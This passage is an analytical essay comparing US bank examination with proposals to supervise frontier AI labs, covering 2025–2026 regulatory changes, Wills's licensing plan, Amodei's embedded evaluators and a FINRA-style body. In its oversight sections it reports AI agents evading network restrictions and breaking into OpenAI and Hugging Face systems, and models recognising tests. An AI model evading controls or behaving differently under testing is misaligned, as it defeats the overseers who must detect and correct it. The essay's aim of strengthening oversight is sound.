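Examiner numbers are harder to trace because the available counts cover different agencies and kinds of staff. The FDIC and the OCC each cut about a fifth of their examiners between 1979 and 1984. Beyhaghi and colleagues put the current national total at more than 7,000. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the biggest banks, refers to over 5,000 government examiners, as quoted in *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, an American Affairs review of Conti-Brown and Vanatta's book. Those two figures differ by more than many of the changes one would want to measure.

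The formal powers behind examination have mostly grown. In 1935 the FDIC's main enforcement power was to terminate a bank's insurance, and later laws added binding orders, fines and wider powers to remove bank officials. At an event recorded in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025), Conti-Brown said that after a crisis or scandal, Congress usually summons the supervisors, yells at them for their failures, and then passes a law that expands their discretion.

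But discretion also allows supervisors to do less. The agencies can leave these powers unused for years without any vote in Congress. Tarullo notes that between 2018 and 2021 they formally stated that their supervisory guidance does not legally bind banks. This gave examiners less to rely on when a bank refused to follow the guidance.

### The Federal Reserve's new principles

President Trump named Michelle Bowman the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That October, her division sent supervisors a statement of new operating principles. When the Federal Reserve (2025) published it in November, Bowman said it was meant to sharpen the focus of supervision, not narrow it.

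In April 2026, Guynn and Williams issued an expanded version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, which told staff not to assume that current or past practices should continue. The Federal Reserve could put the four-page memo into effect immediately, without the public process that a regulation requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) explains.

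Under the memo, examiners may issue a supervisory finding about a bank's safety only if a weakness has significantly harmed the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left alone. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", and the memo defines abnormal as substantially higher than significant. Examiners can mention smaller weaknesses in nonbinding observations. If a bank discovers a serious weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, it should normally get an observation rather than a finding.

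The memo also changes how examiners close findings. They should rely on the bank's internal auditors to confirm that a problem has been fixed, unless they have judged those auditors ineffective or the auditors have not checked the fix. They may no longer keep a finding open to see whether the fix lasts, but they can issue a new finding if it doesn't. Before examiners conduct a review that compares large banks with one another, a senior official must decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. The memo also encourages banks to report supervisors who don't follow the principles.

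In October 2025 Bowman also told staff that the supervision and regulation division would shrink from nearly 500 authorized posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, mainly through retirements and voluntary departures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The division works for the Board in Washington, while most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks, so the plan doesn't cut the number of examiners by 30%. But the Board's staff review the Reserve Banks' work and help decide on enforcement, and at Silicon Valley Bank the memorandum that needed their agreement was still a draft after seven months. Having fewer staff might slow such decisions further unless the Board also removes some of the steps, which might speed them up. PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve to Cut Staff and Management Layers at Supervision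 Division* reports that Warren called the cuts a return to the Federal Reserve's "pre-2008 financial crisis playbook".

### The FDIC and OCC rule

The other two agencies chose the slower route of writing a regulation. They proposed it in October 2025, received 36 comments and adopted it on August 27, 2026, effective November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

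The OCC and FDIC's regulation, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), defines "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase Congress had left undefined. A practice qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The agencies proposed a lower bar for supervisory findings, which would let examiners act if they could reasonably expect material harm under foreseeable conditions or if the bank had broken a banking law.

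Harm to financial condition means harm to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which are all the CAMELS components except management. Examiners can still criticize bad management, but they have to connect it to one of these five.

The FDIC is also applying the new approach to old cases. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the agency is ending two older kinds of criticism and will either close each outstanding one or convert it into a finding under the new standard.

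A future vice chair could withdraw the Federal Reserve's memo as quickly as Bowman's staff issued it, but the FDIC and the OCC would need another rulemaking to undo their regulation, which took ten months from proposal to adoption. Much of the examining practice it replaces could be changed without a rulemaking, so the new limits on examiners may last longer than that practice did.

### Did examiners need restraining?

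The case for these changes is fairly strong on paperwork. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had many more open findings on computer systems and vendors than on the interest-rate risk that ruined it. The FDIC and the OCC cite the bank's failure as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. One supporter of their rule told them that bank employees spend more and more time complying with examiners' demands. The Bank Policy Institute goes further and says that supervision has become "operational control of our nation's banks", which is hard to reconcile with the many findings that large banks left open for more than a year.

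The other main complaint is secrecy, since a bank can hardly contest a standard it isn't allowed to read. Another supporter of the rule argued that findings had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private demands on individual banks. Along with the rule, the OCC published its internal manual on supervisory findings for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). The Federal Reserve now requires findings to be in plain language and specific enough for a typical bank employee to know what fixing the weakness would look like. These changes are worth keeping whatever happens to the rest.

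The Federal Reserve's memo might even have helped at Silicon Valley Bank. Under the memo, a loss is significant if it would leave a bank less than well capitalized at either historical cost or fair value. By September 2022 the bank's unrealized losses exceeded its capital, so it would have failed the fair-value test while its official capital still looked healthy. Its examiners could then have issued a finding about the bonds, which they never did. But they would have had more trouble justifying their liquidity findings of November 2021, when deposits were plentiful, the losses were only about a tenth of capital, and the bank could still have fixed its problems cheaply.

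### Will warnings come later?

Opponents of the FDIC and OCC rule object most to the word "likely". In 1966 John Horne, who chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, told Congress that a practice was unsafe if its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss, and several courts later adopted that definition. Several commenters told the agencies that once serious harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it, and that the new standard would stop examiners from acting on improbable but very large dangers. The agencies answered that harm has to be more than possible. They refused to say what percentage counts as "likely" or over what period examiners should judge it.

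Whether a practice counts as unsafe can depend on the period considered. If a practice has a 10% chance of ruining a bank in any one year, the chance over seven years is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. An examiner considering seven years could reasonably call the practice unsafe, while the bank's lawyers, considering one year, could reasonably say that it doesn't meet the definition.

The requirement of material harm is also harder to meet at larger banks. The agencies exempted individuals from the new definition because one employee of a large bank could rarely do enough damage to meet it. The same reasoning applies to a badly run office. JPMorgan made a large profit despite the London Whale's losses, so weak controls in that office might not have counted as a threat to the bank's financial condition.

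Some commenters argued that weak policies and procedures can warn of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated the link and that the claim did not match supervisory experience. Washington Mutual is a good counterexample, because its own reviewers found far too many errors in loans from outside brokers about four years before the losses came, while profits were still healthy. Under the new rule, an examiner could still have argued that such careless lending was likely to harm the bank. But the bank's examiners found that argument hard to press under a looser standard, and the new rule requires more proof.

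Washington Mutual's regulator relied on the bank's own database to track whether problems had been fixed, and later could produce no evidence that many of them had been. This is another reason not to rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm fixes.

Under the new standards, examiners will probably make fewer pointless demands of banks. They will probably also be slower to warn banks whose profits look good, which are the banks that markets and depositors are least likely to warn. How much slower depends on the examiners. The American Action Forum, which sees merit in the rule, cautions that the change may remain largely theoretical unless the culture among supervisors changes too.

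### Presidential control

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of independent agencies, and it directly affects the FDIC, according to *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump* (Gargano, 2026). Presidents could already remove the comptroller of the currency, so they can now dismiss the leaders of two of the three federal bank supervisors over a disagreement about how to treat a bank.

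The Federal Reserve is the exception. In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day as *Slaughter*, a Supreme Court majority let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The majority also upheld the law that lets a president remove governors only for cause.

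The Court based this exception on the long American tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. Bank supervision benefits because the governors responsible for monetary policy are also responsible for supervision. In a footnote, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve "with its existing enforcement authorities" but left open whether Congress could add regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question, in dissent, about whether all the existing regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy. Examiners' legal protection is therefore somewhat less secure than that of the officials who set interest rates.

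So far, protection from removal has done little to keep supervision stable. The Federal Reserve has the best protected leaders of the three agencies, yet it put its changes into effect before the other two finished theirs. The president did not have to fire anyone to bring this about, because he could choose the vice chair for supervision. An examination program for AI labs that depended on agency discretion could change just as fast after one appointment, while the labs kept any benefit that Congress had written into law.

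A president might also want to use examiners for other purposes rather than have them do less. The American Affairs review concludes that supervision is too powerful and flexible for any administration to give up voluntarily. In the 1930s Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve Board, wanted to use examiners to encourage lending when the economy was weak. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, supervisors were helping the government find and seize Japanese-owned property, and they later pressed banks to buy war bonds.

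The review also cites research on countries with weak legal institutions, where stricter supervision made it easier for politically connected firms to borrow and harder for well-run ones. Conti-Brown and Vanatta found little evidence of such abuse in the United States, but their history ends in 1980. Ratings and most findings are still confidential, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if an official used an examination to reward or punish a bank.

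## Proposals to examine AI labs as banks are examined

Several proposals would send examiners into AI labs, much as banking agencies send examiners into banks. None of them offers labs anything like deposit insurance, so each needs another way to get labs to open their files. Wills would require labs to hold a license, while Anthropic's chief executive hopes that labs will volunteer. Supporters of a self-regulatory body for the industry want Congress to make membership compulsory.

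### A license in place of insurance

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills's full argument, supports supervising an industry only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision has a real chance of working. Wills thinks AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meet all these conditions.

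Under this scheme, a lab would have to accept supervision before training a model above a legal threshold of computing power. It would send supervisors regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. If something worried them, they could ask for more information, read internal documents and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one lab to another. But if they found a serious risk, Wills would let them delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the license. They could also delay a release to give critical institutions time to adapt, so that a power company, for example, could repair its software before the public got a model that was good at breaking into it.

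Most state banks turned down the Federal Reserve's loans and its examiners, but a lab that refused Wills's supervisors would have to stop training large models. The closest banking precedent is probably the 1865 tax on state bank notes, which made it unprofitable to stay outside the federal system. Banks had a strong reason to accept examiners in 1933 because insurance came with them. But a license would give labs nothing new, since they already train models without one, so they would have good reason to fight Wills's law in Congress or ask for something in exchange.

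A license has one advantage over insurance. The FDIC can hardly threaten to take insurance away from a huge bank, but a supervisor's threat to stop a lab from training its next model would be easier to believe, because customers could keep using the current one. Stopping the lab would still be politically difficult. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled a model that rivaled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

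Computing power is a crude test of which labs need supervision, because a well-designed model can outperform one that took more computing power to train. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank examiners already oversee the whole company. Wills's scheme partly takes this approach, because one large training run would bring the developer under supervision, and supervisors could then look at its other models and at how its own staff use them.

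Wills accepts that supervisors with this much discretion could make arbitrary or biased decisions, and that labs might not know how to comply. Wills's answer is careful design and good hiring, which is a little weak. Banking still has no agreed standard of safety, as Tarullo complains, and the stricter definition of an unsafe practice that the OCC and the FDIC adopted in 2026 may make examiners slower to act. An AI supervisor would have to choose between broad discretion and strict definitions with much less experience of the warning signs of harm.

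The supervisor's job might also grow. Once officials can read a lab's files, Congress may ask them to check for privacy violations, discrimination and anything else that worries voters. This is a reasonable concern, given how few of the examiners' findings at Silicon Valley Bank dealt with the risk that ruined it. Wills would limit the supervisor to the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators, which only works if those regulators are ready to handle those issues.

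### Why banking is a closer match than nuclear power

An examiner's daily work at an AI lab would look much more like bank examination than nuclear inspection, although a reactor accident is more like the disasters people fear from AI than a bank failure is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants need to see pumps and valves, which stay in one place and change slowly. Banks and AI labs do most of their work on computers, change their business quickly and produce far more records than any outsider could read.

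There are also only a few leading AI labs, so a government could afford a permanent team for each, as the Federal Reserve can for the eight largest banking groups. Each team would get to know one lab well and follow it all year through regular reports, meetings and occasional deeper investigations.

The case for year-round oversight is that an AI model can do damage long before its release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

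Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught this. Such tests also reveal little about a lab's own monitoring, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work inside labs, but the argument is sound. An examiner who saw the traffic in May might have asked about it sooner. But in 2012 the OCC had evidence that JPMorgan had breached its risk limits and did not investigate.

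Examiners would also have to work much faster than they do at banks. Under the Federal Reserve's standard timetable, a finding can take three months to reach a bank's directors, about as long as the OpenAI incident lasted. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long a system takes to build and to check. If checking takes longer than building, the examiners' letter may describe a model the lab has already replaced.

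### What examiners would need to see

A sensible starting point is to let examiners see whatever the lab's own safety staff rely on, or ought to rely on, which could be quite a lot.

| Evidence | What examiners could use it for |
|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning as it works | Looking for plans to deceive people or evade controls |
| Logs of the model's output, with customers' identities removed | Seeing how it behaves in ordinary use |
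| A version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests | Finding out what someone could do with it after getting past its safeguards |
| The model's internal workings | Checking for hidden behavior, as the tools for this improve |
| Training data, occasionally | Checking whether someone has tampered with it |

Examiners would have little need for the lab's training algorithms, which are valuable trade secrets. They would usually begin by checking how the lab finds and controls its own risks, as bank examiners do. If the lab reported a surprisingly good result on a safety test, the examiners could rerun the test themselves.

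There is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is, which is a serious difficulty for examiners. Bank examiners have capital ratios, and nuclear regulators have estimates of how often a reactor's core will be damaged. This is partly an argument for supervision, since examiners can adapt to better science more easily than a legislature can rewrite rules. But it also makes their job harder. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners concentrated on its management even though its losses were public. Examiners at an AI lab would not have such figures, so they could easily spend most of their time reviewing procedures. They would need the skill and computing power to run their own tests.

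AI examiners would also depend on the lab's honesty, because they could read only a small part of its records and would rely on its staff to sort the rest. A law on AI examiners would therefore need criminal penalties for falsifying a lab's records, like those for bankers who falsify their books.

The most dangerous thing an examiner could lose is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Someone who stole them would have the lab's main product and could remove the model's safeguards, whereas stealing a bank's loan files does not give the thief the bank's money. Wills warns that supervisors' access would make them a target for hackers. The simplest precaution is to keep the weights on the lab's own computers and have examiners go there when they need to study a model's internal workings.

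Examiners could do most other tasks remotely, so they probably don't need a permanent office in the lab. They may learn less that way, though, since bank examiners seem to learn less off-site.

### The Wharton article and its critics

In May 2026 two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published an opinion article that called bank supervision "the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". They argued that banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and too changeable for one-time approval, and that the same is true of AI labs. They preferred supervision to product-safety laws or a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before companies sell them. The blog post *Experts Everywhere* quotes the article to attack it.

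The comparison with drugs is convincing. A pill stays the same after approval, while a lab can keep changing its model and may use it internally before anyone outside has approved it. The argument about markets needs some adjustment. An AI lab's customers and investors have nothing like deposit insurance, so they have more reason to monitor the lab than most depositors have to monitor their bank. But many of the people whom a dangerous model could hurt are neither customers nor investors, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

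The supervisor the professors propose could fund itself with fees from the industry. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, while expert staff would have some protection from daily politics. Both the funding and the staff protections have weaknesses familiar from banking. If five labs paid equal fees, each would supply 20% of the supervisor's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to the OTS. And a new leader could still change what the staff are allowed to do, as the Federal Reserve's recent memo did for its examiners.

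*Experts Everywhere* objects on different grounds, saying that bank examiners were too incompetent, lazy or complacent to notice that Signature, First Republic and another failed bank, Silvergate, had borrowed short-term and lent long-term. The record of bank supervision is poor enough to justify caution, but Signature's examiners had already considered stronger action in 2022 and were too slow to take it. Their delay calls for deadlines and clearer powers more than for smarter examiners.

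The post also argues that the federal government can't keep secrets from Chinese hackers or stop its own employees from leaking. This objection is stronger, and it is another good reason to leave the weights at the lab. But much of what examiners learn would still end up in government files, and a report on how to get past a model's safeguards would be useful even to an attacker who didn't have the weights.

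Finally, the post says that experts should advise the government's decision makers, not make decisions themselves. It cites *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. After that decision, Congress can still give supervisors discretion in clear terms, but a vague AI law would probably leave them fighting over their powers in court.

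Peter Conti-Brown, the Wharton professor who wrote the history of bank supervision with Sean Vanatta, argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026) for using stress tests alongside bank-style supervision. In a bank stress test, supervisors imagine a severe recession and calculate how much capital each bank would have left. Nobody can do the same calculation for an AI lab, but a supervisor could stage an emergency, for example by having a model try to break out of a sealed test network and timing how long the lab takes to notice and shut it down. Running the same exercise at every lab would let examiners compare labs much as they compare banks in cross-bank reviews.

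### Evaluators without a veto

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a voluntary version, citing bank examiners as a precedent. Independent evaluators would work permanently inside AI labs, with nearly the same access as the labs' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings with limited redactions.

Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objected that the resemblance is superficial because Amodei's evaluators could investigate and report but, unlike bank examiners, could not give orders. Hill said that if a lab chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look a lot like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without the government. Hill's comments come from a CNBC report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized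 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models from the main labs, confirmed in the same report that evaluators have no veto. They can find a risk that the lab missed and make sure the lab knows about it before deciding. The early comptrollers of the currency were in a similar position.

Hill is right about the powers, but Amodei's evaluators could publish their findings, which bank examiners can't do. A critical report can't start a run on an AI lab, so there is less reason to keep it secret than a bank's rating, except for details that would help hackers or competitors. Publicity could put real pressure on a lab that worries about its customers, investors or Congress, but it would do less to stop a lab willing to accept bad press to stay ahead of its competitors.

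How evaluators are paid is another problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a lab they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who run the Anthropic contract may still want to keep it.

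The government could strengthen such evaluators without hiring examiners of its own. In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes that the government empower outside evaluators and secure their access, so that a lab could not end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Leicht also warns against giving national security agencies too large a role, because this would move power over AI far from democratic oversight.

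Rosenbacke and colleagues would start smaller, by having each lab name the person who can stop a training run or a release and say whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop the lab would come later, and then a law. They argue that bank supervision also began by agreement and later became compulsory, but American examiners got their powers from statutes, in New York in 1829 and nationally in 1863. The voluntary steps could still be useful, but American banking history gives little reason to expect them to lead to a law.

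### A self-regulatory body

The rival model from finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a similar body for AI labs in Lawfare in April 2026. Every major lab except xAI already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk but, unlike FINRA, has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervisor.

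Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan for a similar body on July 14, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Within a week, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) then filled in many details the other plans had left out.

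| Proposal | Who employs the examiners | Strongest power over a lab | What the lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | A government agency | Revoking its license | Permission to train large models |
| Amodei | Outside organizations | Publishing what they find | Perhaps some public trust |
| Thomas | A private body that a federal agency supervises | Suspending a model or imposing a large fine | A vote on who sits on the body's board, and freedom to cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law |

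Thomas's proposal would cover any company with a model that took at least 10²⁶ basic calculations to train, a level that only a handful of models reach. Foreign labs would have to follow the rules but could not vote. The body's staff would audit how labs choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before a lab could use it, even internally. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the federal agency would handle suspensions and large fines. A lab could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. Cato Institute (2026) describes a lighter version in which accredited evaluators would test and audit labs but the rules need not apply to every model.

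The best reason to prefer a private body is pay. Thomas thinks that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn that much. The industry could easily afford it. A team of 22, about the number the New York Fed had working on each of its largest firms in 2014, would cost $22 million a year per lab at that rate. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

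Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract some experts for lower pay. That may work for a few people, but savings and loans regularly hired away their experienced examiners in the 1980s, when the pay gap was far smaller. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that a body funded by its members doesn't need Congress to approve its budget each year. Thomas would instead collect the money from companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. No single lab could then threaten to cut off the examiners' funding, which is a clear improvement on fees paid directly by the labs.

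Capture is the obvious danger, and Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the public interest needs stronger protection than an industry body can provide. Thomas's main protection is a board with two or three more independent members than industry members. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. But under his proposal, a new independent member would need majority support from both groups, so on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry members could block any candidate they thought too strict. The federal agency could also veto a candidate, but it could not force one onto the board.

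Thomas expects labs to want strict enforcement against their rivals, but they might instead prefer to go easy on one another. Unlike Indiana's nineteenth-century banks, they would not have to pay for one another's disasters, so they would have less reason to be strict. The federal agency would have to press the body to be strict, and Thomas would let the agency write a rule itself if the body failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

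The agency's supervision also limits the body's independence from politics. The president could not remove the body's board members, which Thomas considers a major advantage after *Trump v. Slaughter*. But the president could replace the head of the supervising agency, which would approve the body's rules and budget. A hostile president would find it harder to change the examiners' work than the Federal Reserve's leaders did in 2025, but could still block new rules.

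None of this gives labs a benefit as concrete as deposit insurance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) comes closer. It proposes protecting labs that choose to get certified from some lawsuits over customers' misuse. In July 2026, labs wanted a FINRA-style body mostly for predictability. The month before, the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a new model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. The labs' interest in a regulator grew after the government showed that it could interrupt their business, much as New York's banks accepted examiners in 1829 when their charters were about to expire.

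## What AI labs now give the government, and what they receive

As of December 2026, AI labs in the United States give government testers access to some of their models, and the largest have agreed to hire outside auditors, but both arrangements are voluntary. State laws require labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No federal law requires labs to accept examination or provides them a benefit in return for access.

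| Arrangement | Access the lab gives | What the lab receives | Binding? | Reaches internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the Commerce Department | New models, before and after release | Extra testing | No | Not clearly; the agreements centre on public release |
| Executive order of June 2026 | New models, for a 30-day review | Perhaps less risk of a sudden ban | No | Not clearly |
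| White House accord of September 2026 | An outside auditor, whom the lab hires | Perhaps a delay to binding rules | No | It could, but nobody has spelled this out |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing | Yes | Yes, on paper |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing | Yes | Yes, through the framework |
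| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A public safety framework, and a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Nothing | Yes | Yes, through the framework |

### Testing at the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, agreeing to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. In return, a lab gets another set of testers and can tell its customers that the government has looked at its model, but it would lose little if it stopped sharing its models.

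CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If good AI engineers cost $1 million a year each, as Thomas estimates, CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten of them and leave nothing for computers. In April 2026 CAISI got a new director, who was gone within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute now runs both. CAISI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress started asking why in August.

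Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a news report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, so his department seems to have accepted the change.

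Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI badly needs the money, but the critics have the better case as long as the reports stay unpublished, because outsiders could not tell whether an official had changed one. Labs may also share less if they think their test results could reach officials they are in a dispute with.

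Presidents have a lot of power over bank examiners too, but federal law requires the agencies to examine every bank. Congress has never set up CAISI by statute, so the administration can change its work without Congress's approval.

### The White House accord

In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting labs to submit new models for a 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The National Security Agency leads the program, which tests how good the models are at hacking.

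On June 12 the government imposed export controls that made Anthropic disable two models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime, improvised from powers not designed for AI and with no due process for the company. Since then, labs have had a practical reason to cooperate with voluntary testing, because they may hear the government's objections before a release instead of after. But the government hasn't promised to leave cooperating labs alone.

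After several incidents that summer of AI agents escaping their makers' control, the White House asked for more. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to give the responsible staff enough authority, to bring in outside assessors, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

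The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for following it up. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

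On December 3 the task force met the companies and agreed on dates. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, which it owns. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies will also "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the end of January.

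The companies have 28 days to choose an auditor, much less time than Federal Reserve examiners allow for preparing a single routine examination. A company could probably sign a contract in that time, but it would have trouble agreeing on the much more important matter of what the auditor may see. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

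In return, the companies may be getting more time before Congress regulates them. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposed when the companies signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". If it persuades enough people that the companies can police themselves, they will have given up little for that time. But an auditor who finds serious problems could give Congress a reason to act.

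Outsiders can find serious problems if a lab gives them enough access. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that outside researchers with three weeks of deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps in it. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires a large lab to publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the lab's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The lab also sends summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Of the arrangements in force, this comes closest to the regular reports that banks send their examiners, but the lab writes the summary and the state sends nobody to check it.

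Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, says that a company can comply with California's SB 53 by publishing a document that covers every required heading but reveals almost nothing, and he gives xAI's framework as an example. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance nationwide and abroad, so it matters whether the state accepts such documents.

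New York's law has broadly the same requirements for labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law gives some power to write rules to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks. The department knows how to examine a firm, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can practically or constitutionally regulate California software companies as closely as a federal agency could.

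Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The lab chooses and pays the auditor. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for AI, and gives no state agency explicit power to write them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible, with only the distant threat of a lawsuit to stop them. That seems likely, because an auditor of AI labs might have only two or three clients and would depend on each of them even more than the OTS did on Washington Mutual.

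A bill in California would go further and station auditors inside the labs. This would give the state something like the resident teams of examiners at the largest banks.

### Audits in return for preemption

Labs would like Congress to preempt these state laws, meaning override them with a single federal law. Preemption is the only sizeable benefit that any of the recent bills would give labs in return for outside inspection.

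| Proposal | Who would inspect the labs | How the government could stop a model | State laws on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Private auditors with a federal license | Ask a court for an injunction against a violation | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private auditors with a federal license | Issue an emergency order, even for internal use | Overridden on reporting and audits |
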